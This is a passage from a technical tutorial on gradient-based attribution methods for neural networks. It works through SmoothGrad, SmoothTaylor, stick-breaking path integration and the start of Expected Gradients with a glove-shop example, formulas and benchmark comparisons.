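Differentiation and averaging can be swapped under mild conditions, which ordinary ReLU networks meet, so

$$\nabla \tilde F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

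SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as $n$ grows. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state this identity in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* and compare it to the Gaussian blur used in image editing. Here the blur is applied to the model's output as a function of its input, not to the image itself.

For the gloves, the slope in $x_2$ is 1 where $x_2$ is the smaller number and 0 elsewhere, so SmoothGrad's value for $x_2$ is the probability that noise makes $x_2$ smaller than $x_1$. At $(1,3)$ the gap is 2, and the difference between the two noise terms has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so

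$$\mathrm{SG}(1,3) = \big(\Phi(\sqrt2/\sigma),\ 1-\Phi(\sqrt2/\sigma)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ this is about $(0.92, 0.08)$, so SmoothGrad detects that the right gloves matter. With $\sigma = 0.3$, about one copy in a million crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$, and $x_2$ gets practically nothing. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the values approach $(1/2, 1/2)$. The answer thus depends on a setting that nothing in the shop's business determines.

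SmoothGrad does not satisfy completeness, because it returns slopes and never multiplies them by a change in the features. Ancona and colleagues call this a local attribution. The values $(0.92, 0.08)$ at $(1,3)$ sum to the number of pairs sold only by coincidence, since the two slopes of $\min$ always sum to 1, even at $(2,6)$, where the shop sells two pairs. Multiplying the slopes by the features' values does not restore completeness. At $(1,3)$ that gives $(0.92, 0.24)$, which sums to 1.16 instead of 1.

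### What absolute values change

Many heatmaps show only the size of the gradient and ignore its sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They suggested that the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

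Averaging the gradients and then taking the absolute value gives the size of the blurred model's slopes. Some versions take the absolute value before averaging, including the formula that Sarpong and Commey give for SmoothGrad. They point out that the result then no longer matches the blurred model's gradient.

The lamp function from the previous section, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, shows how. Its slope is $1 - 2x_2$ in $x_1$ and $1 - 2x_1$ in $x_2$. At $(1/2, 1/2)$ both slopes are 0, and their signed averages are also 0 because positive and negative noise cancel. The average of each slope's absolute value is about $1.6\sigma$, so it grows with the noise level. No function has these averaged absolute values as its gradient. The average for $x_1$ depends only on $x_2$, the average for $x_2$ depends only on $x_1$, and both follow the same V-shaped curve with a rounded tip. In a gradient, the derivative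 of the first component with respect to $x_2$ must equal the derivative of the second with respect to $x_1$. Here that would require the curve to have the same slope everywhere, but its slope changes around the tip.

The unsigned version can still be useful because it flags features whose influence changes direction nearby. But it cannot distinguish $x_1 + x_2$ from $x_1 - x_2$, because it assigns $(1,1)$ to both.

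### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argued that it does not. They expanded the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the input and averaged. The odd-order terms cancel because the noise is symmetric. For a single feature, writing $M$ for the derivative of $F$, the result is

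$$\mathrm{SG}(x) \approx M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x) + \dots$$

Seo and colleagues saw no smoothing term in this series. They concluded that SmoothGrad adds higher derivatives to the plain gradient, and conjectured that the maps look better because of those derivatives.

The series is right for smooth functions, but the conclusion does not follow, because this is how a Gaussian blur looks when written out in derivatives. Suppose the gradient oscillates, with $M(x) = \sin(\omega x)$. Differentiating twice multiplies it by $-\omega^2$, so the series becomes

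$$\Big(1 - \frac{\sigma^2\omega^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^4\omega^4}{8} - \dots\Big)\sin(\omega x) = e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\sin(\omega x)$$

A slow oscillation with $\sigma\omega = 0.2$ keeps 98% of its height, while a fast one with $\sigma\omega = 3$ keeps about 1%, so the averaging is smoothing in the ordinary sense.

The analysis also fits ReLU networks badly. Higher derivatives are zero inside a linear region, so for the gloves at $(1,3)$ the series gives $(1,0)$ at any noise level. The true average at $\sigma = 1$ is $(0.92, 0.08)$. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise smooth, and rely on networks' ability to approximate smooth functions. They did not test the series experimentally because its terms are intractable to compute.

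Their second result, about VarGrad, holds up better. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over the noisy copies instead of the mean. They found that it does not depend on the gradient at the input, which makes sense because adding a linear function to the model shifts every gradient by the same amount and leaves the variance unchanged. For the gloves with $\sigma = 1$, VarGrad gives the left and right gloves the same score, 0.07, which is above zero because the slopes change nearby.

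Later work analyzes SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred model. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows that if the original model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the blurred model's gradient changes by at most $L/\sigma$ per unit. More noise therefore gives more stable explanations, but they describe a model further from the real one. For example, with $x_2$ fixed at 3, raising $x_1$ from 2.9 to 3.1 flips the plain gradient of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, while SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ only moves from $(0.53, 0.47)$ to $(0.47, 0.53)$.

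Stability matters when someone is trying to manipulate the explanation. Wang and colleagues searched for tiny changes to an image that alter the heatmap but not the prediction. They tested 500 images from each of two smaller datasets and 1,000 from ImageNet. SmoothGrad and a variant that uses uniform instead of Gaussian noise both resisted these attacks better than the plain gradient and IG on most measures.

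Blurring also gives ReLU networks nonzero second derivatives, which they otherwise lack inside their linear regions. *SmoothHess* (2023) uses this to measure interactions between features, and estimates the second derivatives from gradients alone. In the glove example at $\sigma = 1$, the mixed second derivative is about 0.10. It is positive because an extra right glove makes an extra left glove more valuable. Attributions that give each feature a single number can't show this interaction.

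The shape of the noise matters less than its size. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared Gaussian noise with four other noise distributions, and none was best on every measure. With Gaussian noise, a score for how well the map matches the object's location rose from 0.64 for the plain gradient to 0.70, while a score for how sharply the map singles out a few pixels fell from 0.56 to 0.52.

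### How far the noisy copies are from the input

SmoothGrad changes each pixel only a little, but the changes add up across the image, so the method is less local than it is usually described. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. If each ranges from 0 to 1, the diagonal of the cube of possible images, from all black to all white, is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ units long. Noise at 15% of the range moves a copy about $0.15 \times 388 \approx 58$ units. Nearly every copy lies within half a unit of that distance, so the samples form a thin shell around the input and leave the space inside it almost empty.

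A mid-gray image is 194 units from black. Its noisy copies are 58 units from it, as far as the copy that IG dims by 30%, but in a very different direction. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15 units along IG's segment, so almost all of the 58 units are perpendicular to the segment. SmoothGrad therefore samples images off IG's segment and makes practically no progress toward black.

Whether the model's behavior at that distance is worth averaging depends on its training. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on noisy images also made the gradient maps cleaner, and that using noise in both training and explanation gave the cleanest maps. A model trained this way has seen images like the ones SmoothGrad uses. For other models, the noisy copies may be off-distribution, just as half-faded photographs may be for IG.

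Some of the noisy copies are not valid images. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, checked 1,000 ImageNet images at 20% noise. About 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every image was affected. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level so that about 95% of its noisy values stay in range. The noise level depends on the pixel's distance to the nearer limit, so a pixel that is already fully black or white gets no noise. AdaptGrad therefore produces fewer invalid values, but it explores less around the darkest and brightest pixels.

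### SmoothGrad and IG as two linear fits

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) puts SmoothGrad, IG and six other methods into one framework, called local function approximation. An explanation is a simple model $g$ that imitates the real model $F$ in some neighborhood of the input. Choosing a method means choosing the kind of simple model, the neighborhood and a loss that measures how badly $g$ imitates $F$.

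All eight methods use a linear model, $g(x) = w \cdot x$, and the explanation is the list of weights $w$. For the gradient methods, the loss is the squared distance between the two models' gradients. SmoothGrad's neighborhood is $x + \varepsilon$, with separate Gaussian noise in every dimension, so it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla F(x+\varepsilon) - w\big\|^2$$

The mean of a set of vectors is the single vector closest to them on average, so the best $w$ is the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient.

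IG with a reference point of zero comes from scaling the input instead of adding noise. Its neighborhood consists of the points $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is a single random number between 0 and 1. IG differentiates with respect to the scaling of each feature, which by the chain rule multiplies each partial derivative by $x_i$. The best weight is therefore $x_i$ times the average partial derivative along the segment from zero to $x$.

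This result depends on all the features sharing one $\alpha$. If each feature had its own random factor, the points would fill the whole box between the reference point and the input. For the gloves, $x_1$ would exceed $x_2$ one time in six, and the credits would be $(0.83, 0.50)$. The right-hand gloves would then get credit, but the credits would sum to 1.33 for one pair sold.

If $F$ is linear, SmoothGrad returns its weights and IG returns each weight times the feature's value. Han and colleagues count this in SmoothGrad's favor for continuous data, because an explanation that is a linear model should recover a linear model exactly. But they note that IG would also recover the weights if the factor $x_i$ were dropped. The criterion favors methods that return slopes, so it doesn't suit someone who wants to divide the output into credits for each feature.

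Their main theoretical result is a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any allowed simple model can achieve over the entire input space. If $F$ is not linear, $d$ is above zero. Any explanation, however accurate in its own neighborhood, has a worst-case loss of at least $d$ in some other neighborhood. The proof takes this other neighborhood to be the straight line from $x$ to the input where the explanation's loss is highest.

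For the gloves, the weights $(1,0)$ match the gradient exactly near $(1,3)$. At $(3,1)$ the true gradient is $(0,1)$, so the loss of these weights is 2. The best compromise over the whole space is $(1/2, 1/2)$, which has a loss of $1/2$ everywhere, so $d = 1/2$. Any neighborhood that includes $(3,1)$ therefore confirms the theorem for the weights $(1,0)$.

The theorem shows that no single explanation is best for every neighborhood. That is no reason to think an explanation fails on the inputs a user cares about, because the worst input may be one the model will never receive. Given the theorem, choosing between SmoothGrad and IG means deciding which inputs the explanation should describe.

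Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a small network that estimates life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as its economy and health care. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the output. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when the features were altered by adding Gaussian noise, while IG and the methods based on removing features did best when the features were set to zero. The ranking of methods therefore depended on how the test altered the features, so a deletion score, which replaces pixels with a constant, is biased toward methods like IG.

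### The same answer without gradients

SmoothGrad also coincides with a method that never computes a gradient. LIME, a widely used explanation method, perturbs the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version for continuous features called C-LIME, which draws Gaussian noise around the input and fits an ordinary least-squares line. They proved that with the same noise, C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree in expectation:

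$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F(a)}{\partial a_i}\right] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(F(a),\, a_i\big)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad a = x + \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is SmoothGrad, and the right-hand side is the formula for a regression slope, covariance divided by variance. The two are equal by Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution that follows from integration by parts. Someone who can query a model but not inspect it can therefore estimate SmoothGrad. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) cautions that such estimates are unbiased for the gradient of the blurred function but biased for the gradient of the original.

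The two methods need very different numbers of samples. Suppose the gradient's length never exceeds $G$ and we want SmoothGrad's error to be at most $\eta$ with probability $1-\delta$. Agarwal and colleagues show that it is enough to take

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{G}{\eta}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

where $d$ is now the number of features and $C$ is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, but the number of features hardly matters. With $\delta = 0.01$, going from 15 features to the 150,528 of a color image multiplies the bound by about 2.3. Their bound for C-LIME grows slightly faster than $d$ itself, and a least-squares fit with 150,528 unknown slopes needs at least that many samples to have a unique solution.

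In their experiments, SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations once they used about 100 samples, far fewer than the theory requires. The models were two-layer networks with 2 to 15 input features, for tasks such as predicting bankruptcy, so the result gives little evidence about images.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad is stable, and state that its output changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance. This constant is too small. For $F(x) = |x|$, where $G = 1$, the bound is $0.5/\sigma$, but the blurred slope changes at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$ at $x = 0$. The bound of $L/\sigma$ from *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* holds in this case.

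### SmoothTaylor, a hybrid with IG

IG multiplies gradients by changes in the features, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over a cloud of points. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, combined the two. They start from the first-order Taylor approximation of the output at $x$ as seen from a nearby point $z$:

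$$F(x) - F(z) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(z)\,\big(x_i - z_i\big)$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the difference between $F(x)$ and $F(z)$. SmoothTaylor draws many points $z = x + \varepsilon$ and averages these terms. Each noisy copy serves as a reference point, so the user does not have to choose one. Up to a sign, this is SmoothGrad with each gradient multiplied by the noise added to that copy.

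Goh and colleagues write that SmoothTaylor "loosely satisfies" completeness. The credits do roughly sum to a difference in output, but the difference is between the input and its noisy copies, which they choose to have nearly the same output as the input. The total being divided is therefore close to zero. Stein's lemma shows what the credits measure:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \tilde F_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

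SmoothTaylor measures the blurred model's curvature. For a linear model, it gives every feature zero on average, however large the weights. For the gloves at $\sigma = 1$, it gives both features the same credit, 0.10, but that credit is barely related to the pair the shop sold. The two credits sum to 0.21, while the model's output at the original input exceeds its average over noisy copies by only 0.05.

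SmoothTaylor nevertheless scored better than IG in tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. Goh and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions of each image with random noise and measured the area under the curve of the model's score, where lower is better. For the network DenseNet121, IG with a black reference image scored 23.63. Averaging IG over 20 random-noise reference images lowered this to 21.43, and SmoothTaylor reached 21.13. Most of the gain over ordinary IG thus came with a change of reference image. The tables omit plain SmoothGrad, so it is unclear from them whether multiplying by the noise helps. The rankings also used absolute values, which hide the sign of the curvature.

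With very little noise, SmoothTaylor scored 23.45 to 23.90, about the same as IG with a black image. Goh and colleagues explain that the copies then stay inside the input's own linear region, where the gradient is constant, so averaging doesn't change it. With too much noise, the scores worsened again because the copies were too far away for the Taylor approximation to hold. Since the size of the linear region varies from image to image, Goh and colleagues also searched for the best noise level for each image, and reached 19.55. But the search minimized the same score that they reported, so some of this improvement was guaranteed.

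### SmoothGrad applied to IG

Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that the same averaging works with any gradient-based method. To apply it to IG, we make several noisy copies of the input, run IG from the reference point to each copy, and average the attributions. They found, again judging by eye, that this made IG's maps more coherent. The averaging multiplies IG's computation by the number of copies.

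The combined method keeps a form of completeness. Each run of IG is complete for its own copy, so the averaged credits sum to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\varepsilon)\big] - F(x')$$

which is the blurred model's output at the input minus the original model's output at the reference point. For the gloves with $\sigma = 1$, the credits are $(0.82, 0.13)$. They sum to 0.95, the average number of pairs sold over the noisy copies.

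IG gives the same attributions at $(1,3)$ for all the functions $h_k = x_1 - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from the previous section, so we can use them to compare how much each version detects.

| $k$ | IG | SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.3$ | SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | SmoothGrad applied to IG, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1.00, 0.00)$ | $(0.92, 0.08)$ | $(0.82, 0.13)$ |
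| 50 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1.00, 0.00)$ | $(-2.93, 3.93)$ | $(-8.12, 6.61)$ |

With enough noise, both versions show that $x_2$ matters, but these values are averages over infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, about four land on the far side of the line $x_1 = x_2$, so for $k = 50$ the SmoothGrad value of 3.93 has a standard error of about 1.9. The rarer and steeper the hidden region, the more the result depends on which copies are drawn.

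In their AdaptGrad experiments, Zhou and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to IG with a black reference image. This raised a measure of the information in the map on all three networks, for example from 0.58 to 0.60 on VGG16, but barely changed a measure of how sharply the map singles out pixels. Both measures describe the map itself, not how well it matches the model.

The combined method covers a cone of line segments that start at the reference point and spread out toward the noisy copies. For the color image with 15% noise, the cone's radius is 58 units at the input, 29 at the midpoint and zero at the reference point. The cone covers much more of the input space than IG does, but only through noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Such noise mostly cancels over larger areas, so neither version will darken an entire object, such as a dog, while leaving the lawn behind it unchanged.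 Across a patch of 1,000 pixels, the average brightness of one color channel typically shifts by about 0.5% of the range.

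## Stick-breaking paths: averaging over many random routes

SmoothGrad applied to IG moves the input end of the segment, but each segment is still straight. Stick-breaking Path Integration (SPI), which Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps both ends fixed and draws many random paths from the reference point to the input. It computes an attribution along each path and averages the results. SPI aims to avoid depending on any single path, since each one crosses different linear regions.

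### From a broken stick to a path

A path needs a schedule for each feature, which gives the fraction of its change from reference to input that it has completed at each time $t$ between 0 and 1. In IG, every feature has completed the fraction $t$ at time $t$. SPI draws random schedules instead:

1. Fix the reference point, such as a black image.
2. For one feature, take a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction $\beta_1$. Break a random fraction $\beta_2$ off what remains, and so on.
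3. Give each piece a random time, uniform between 0 and 1. When that time comes, the feature advances by the length of the piece.
4. Do the same for every other feature, with a new stick each time.
5. Integrate the gradient along the resulting path, as in any path method.
6. Repeat from step 2 with new sticks, and average the attributions.

The length of the $k$-th piece is

$$\pi_k = \beta_k\prod_{j<k}(1-\beta_j), \qquad \beta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1, \alpha)$$

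The Beta distribution here produces numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the concentration setting $\alpha$ controls how coarsely the stick breaks. If $t_k$ is the time given to piece $k$, the path is

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + F_i(t)\,(x_i - x'_i), \qquad F_i(t) = \sum_{k:\,t_k \le t}\pi_k$$

Suppose the stick for the right gloves breaks into pieces of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with times 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5. The number of right gloves, which has to go from 0 to 3, then rises to 0.9 at time 0.2, to 1.8 at time 0.5 and to 3 at time 0.7.

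These schedules are step functions, so their slope is zero between jumps and infinite at each jump. The path integral is still well defined if we replace each jump with a straight segment. In practice, a program samples the schedules at a fixed number of times and connects the points with straight lines.

Each path is monotone, and its attributions are complete. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which also averages over several paths, explains that the average is complete too, up to numerical integration error, because completeness is linear in the attributions. Unlike SmoothGrad's noisy copies, the images along these paths keep every pixel value in the valid range, because each value stays between its reference and its final value.

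SPI also treats interchangeable features alike on average, and it does not depend on units because the schedules are fractions. These are the conditions that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn used to single out IG among methods with one monotone path. SPI meets them for every $\alpha$, so they don't help in choosing $\alpha$.

### One bent route for the gloves

Suppose we read the two glove schedules only once, halfway through, when the left glove has covered 80% of its change and the right gloves have covered 10%. The path then runs from $(0,0)$ to $(0.8, 0.3)$ to $(1, 3)$.

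On the first leg, $x_2$ is the smaller number throughout, so it receives the full 0.3 increase in the output. The second leg consists of the points $(0.8 + 0.2s,\ 0.3 + 2.7s)$ for $s$ from 0 to 1. Both numbers equal 0.84 at $s = 0.2$. Until then, $x_2$ is smaller and receives another 0.54. After that, $x_1$ is smaller and receives the last 0.16. The credits are therefore $(0.16, 0.84)$, while the straight line gives $(1, 0)$.

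We can check this by finding which feature reaches each level last. The smaller number reaches a level only when both features have reached it, so the last feature to do so gets the credit for that level. On this path, the right gloves are last for every level up to 0.84.

### The two limits of α

At time $t$, the fraction $F_i(t)$ has an average of $t$ and a variance of

$$\frac{t(1-t)}{\alpha+1}$$

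As $\alpha$ grows, the variance shrinks to zero and the pieces become tiny. Every schedule approaches the straight line $F_i(t) = t$, so for a smooth model SPI approaches IG. Jeon and colleagues point out this limit and show it in heatmaps.

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, $\beta_1$ approaches 1, so the first piece is almost the whole stick. In the limit, each feature stays at its reference value until a random time, when it jumps to its final value. These times are independent and uniform, so every order of the features is equally likely, and the average over paths is the average over random orders, which is Shapley-Shubik. This limit follows from the definition of SPI, but Jeon and colleagues do not claim it.

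The rule about which feature reaches each level last lets us work out the average for the gloves at settings in between.

| $\alpha$ | Paths with $x_1 > x_2$ halfway through | Average credits at $(1,3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 25% | $(0.50, 0.50)$ |
| 2 | 17% | about $(0.75, 0.25)$ |
| 10 | 1.5% | about $(0.90, 0.10)$ |
| very large | 0% | $(1, 0)$ |

At $\alpha = 10$, most of the credit for the right gloves comes from early in the path, when both numbers are small and either one can easily be ahead by chance. For $h_{50}$, the function with the steep hidden region, the average credits at $\alpha = 10$ are about $(-4, 5)$. SPI therefore reveals that region, but far less strongly than averaging the two orders, which gives $(-24, 25)$.

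SPI also fixes IG's problem at the kink. At $(1,1)$, where IG is undefined, random paths almost never stay on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and SPI gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for any finite $\alpha$. With $x_2$ fixed at 3, the credit for $x_1$ changes smoothly as $x_1$ passes 3, without IG's sudden drop.

When $\alpha$ is tiny, a program that evaluates the schedules at 30 steps switches on about 5,000 of a photograph's 150,528 values together at each step, so it averages over random groups of values rather than complete orderings of them.

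### What the spread across paths adds

SPI computes one attribution per path, so it also produces a distribution of credits for each feature. Jeon and colleagues use this distribution in a second heatmap, SPI-P. The average summarizes a feature's credit well if the credit hardly varies between paths, but if it varies widely, they argue, it is better to estimate the probability of a large credit.

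SPI-P treats a feature's credits as normally distributed, with the average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ measured over the sampled paths. It reports the probability that the credit exceeds a threshold $\Theta$:

$$\text{SPI-P}_i = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Theta - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and $\Theta$ is the value that only the top 5% of features exceed in the SPI map. Jeon and colleagues' printed formula omits a factor of 2 in the exponent of the normal distribution, so its value could never fall below 0.29, even for a feature that the model ignores.

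The lamp function shows what the spread can reveal. Its two switches get an average credit of zero at every $\alpha$, but their credits vary from path to path. For stick-breaking paths, the standard deviation of each switch's credit works out to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2q + q^2}{3}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{\alpha+1}$$

This approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and is about 0.25 at $\alpha = 10$. An unused feature has a standard deviation of 0. With a threshold of 0.1 and $\alpha = 10$, SPI-P would be about 0.35 for each switch and 0 for the unused feature, so it recovers the interaction that averaging removes.

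However, the normal distribution can be a poor fit. For the gloves at tiny $\alpha$, the credit for $x_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.9, SPI-P gives a probability of 0.21 instead of the true 0.5. SPI-P also misses features that consistently lower the output, because it counts only credits above a positive threshold.

The average also needs many paths when the credit varies widely between them. For $h_{50}$ at tiny $\alpha$, each path gives $x_2$ a credit of 0 or 50. The mean is 25, and an estimate from 30 paths still has a standard error of about 4.6.

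### Insertion, deletion and ROAR results

Jeon and colleagues ran the insertion and deletion tests on 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three pretrained networks. They compared SPI with five gradient-based methods, including Guided IG, which uses a single adaptive path, and FullGrad, which adds the gradients of the network's bias terms to gradient-times-input.

| Test | Network | IG | Guided IG | FullGrad | SPI |
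|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | VGG-16 | 0.096 | 0.110 | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.704 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.158 | 0.185 | 0.448 | 0.515 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | VGG-16 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.019 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.175 | 0.051 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.131 | 0.018 |

SPI came first in all six comparisons. It scores far higher than IG on insertion, but FullGrad achieves most of that gain without integrating along any path. One likely reason is that insertion starts from a blurred image, where restoring a patch of pixels helps the network much more than restoring the same number of scattered ones. A smoother map would then score better even if it were no more accurate about individual pixels. On deletion, SPI still improves on IG, while FullGrad does much worse than IG.

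The ROAR test used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Jeon and colleagues retrained the network for 100 epochs each time and ran the experiment ten times with different starting weights. With 10% of pixels removed, accuracy fell to 31.0% for SPI, compared with 39.7% for IG and 38.9% for Guided IG. The margins of error were 0.5 to 1.6 points, so the gap is well beyond chance. With 50% removed, accuracy was 16.1% for SPI and 21.5% for IG.

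FullGrad left the network with 67.5% accuracy after the first 10%, although its insertion scores were close to SPI's. ROAR is therefore the better evidence for SPI. Smoothing alone may not be enough to do well on ROAR, since Hooker and colleagues found that SmoothGrad did no better than the plain gradient. But their experiments were different, and Jeon and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, either alone or applied to IG. They report no scores for SPI-P, only heatmaps in which they see a clearer separation between object and background.

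In the heatmaps, the object becomes less speckled as $\alpha$ falls, but a checkered pattern appears in the background, and SPI-P assigns the background high probabilities. Jeon and colleagues do not explain the pattern, which may come from the intermediate images, where nearly all pixel values are either black or at full strength. They report that $\alpha = 10$ gave the best insertion and deletion results.

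Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence against abrupt schedules in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Their path adds image-wide patterns one after another instead of individual pixels. When each pattern switched on in one jump instead of gradually, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores fell from 0.405 to 0.312. They attribute this to less stable numerical integration, which would also affect SPI at low $\alpha$.

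### Recovered components or less noise?

In the glove example, random routes recover something the straight line misses. It is less clear that they do so in an image, because each pixel value has an independent schedule.

For a mid-gray image and a black reference point 194 units away, SPI's images halfway along the path at $\alpha = 10$ are typically about 29 units from IG's half-dimmed copy. That is half the distance that SmoothGrad's copies move at 15% noise. Nearly all of it is fine grain, which cancels over larger areas as SmoothGrad's noise does, so every sampled path brightens the dog and the lawn at nearly the same rate.

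In the glove example, suppose that each glove count is the average of 1,000 separate inputs, each with its own schedule. The random jumps average out, so the two averages move almost exactly along IG's segment. Even as $\alpha$ approaches 0, the right-hand inputs get a total credit of only about 0.002, compared with 0.5 when each side had one input. If a network responds to whether one large region is brighter than another, SPI will usually miss that dependence for the same reason that IG does.

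SPI can still detect nonlinear behavior that involves a few pixels at a time, which is probably common in deep networks. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so the ROAR experiment also involves less averaging than a full-size photograph would. But when gradients fluctuate over tiny distances, averaging them over nearby routes would clean up the map whether or not it recovered anything the straight line misses. Jeon and colleagues did not give IG with SmoothGrad the same number of gradient evaluations as SPI, which a fair comparison would require. They also did not run the more direct test of training a network with a known dependence away from the segment and checking which method detects it.

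Attributions can be made less noisy without leaving the straight line. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) aims to remove the same speckle by sampling along that line, which it links to weighting parts of the path differently. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) add that a path can satisfy completeness and still collect irrelevant gradients where inputs look nothing like real data. Averaging many of these paths does not remove the problem if they all go through such inputs.

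Jeon and colleagues suggest varying the distribution of the jump times. For example, a bell curve would concentrate the movement early or late in the path. But if every feature used the same distribution, this would change only the speed along each path, and the exact attributions would stay the same because a path integral does not depend on speed. Using different distributions for different regions would change the attributions, because the dog could then brighten before the lawn.

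### Cost and later comparisons

The paper doesn't report a running time or the number of paths used for its results. The SPI code defaults to 30 paths of 30 steps with $\alpha = 10$, or roughly 900 gradient evaluations per image. In the *Spectral Integrated Gradients* experiments, IG with 200 steps took about one second per image on an Nvidia B200 data-center GPU. At that rate, SPI would take nearly five seconds.

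Later work does not independently check the scores. Both 2026 papers led by Soyeon Kim share an author with the SPI paper, Jaesik Choi, and cite SPI, but leave it out of their main comparisons. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* describes SPI's purpose as reducing variance, not as finding missing components. The manifold-aligned paper suggests that future work combine its path with multi-path sampling. An undated project archive, leekwoon's *DiffIG GIG Backup*, lists an "SPI" module among its methods, but expands the name as "SmoothGrad Path Integration" and shows no scores.

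We also can't compare SPI's published numbers with those in newer papers. For plain IG on VGG-16 and ImageNet, Jeon and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.096, while *Spectral Integrated Gradients* reports 0.309. The method, network and dataset are nominally the same, so the difference must come from how each team set up the test or ran IG. SPI's score of 0.443 is higher than the spectral method's 0.411, but IG's own score differs threefold between the papers, so this is weak evidence that SPI is better.

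Other recent methods use data to choose the path. The cohort-path method for genetic data connects similar observed genotypes in a graph, follows the shortest route from a healthy control subject to the person whose prediction it explains, and averages the results over several controls. The corners of each route are real genotypes, but the straight segments between them are not. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the path of single inputs with a path of probability distributions and integrates the gradient of the model's average response. It builds the distributions from training data, one feature at a time, so individual values are realistic but their combinations may not be.

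## Random reference points: Expected Gradients and Randomized Path-Integration

Stick-breaking paths leave IG's segment by bending the route between two fixed points. Another way to leave it is to keep every route straight and vary where it starts. If the glove shop's reference point is $(0.9, 0)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the segment to $(1,3)$ begins with more left gloves than right gloves. The two counts become equal at about 0.93, roughly 31% of the way along. Until then $x_2$ is smaller, so it gets about 0.93 of the credit and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.07. The credits still sum to 1 because the output is 0 at both reference points.

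Nothing about the shop singles out either $(0.9, 0)$ or $(0,0)$ as the reference point. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses the assumptions implicit in each choice. For example, with a black image as the reference point, IG always assigns zero attribution to pixels that are black in the photograph, because they don't change along the segment.

### Expected Gradients

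Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single reference point by averaging IG over the training data. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives feature $i$ the credit

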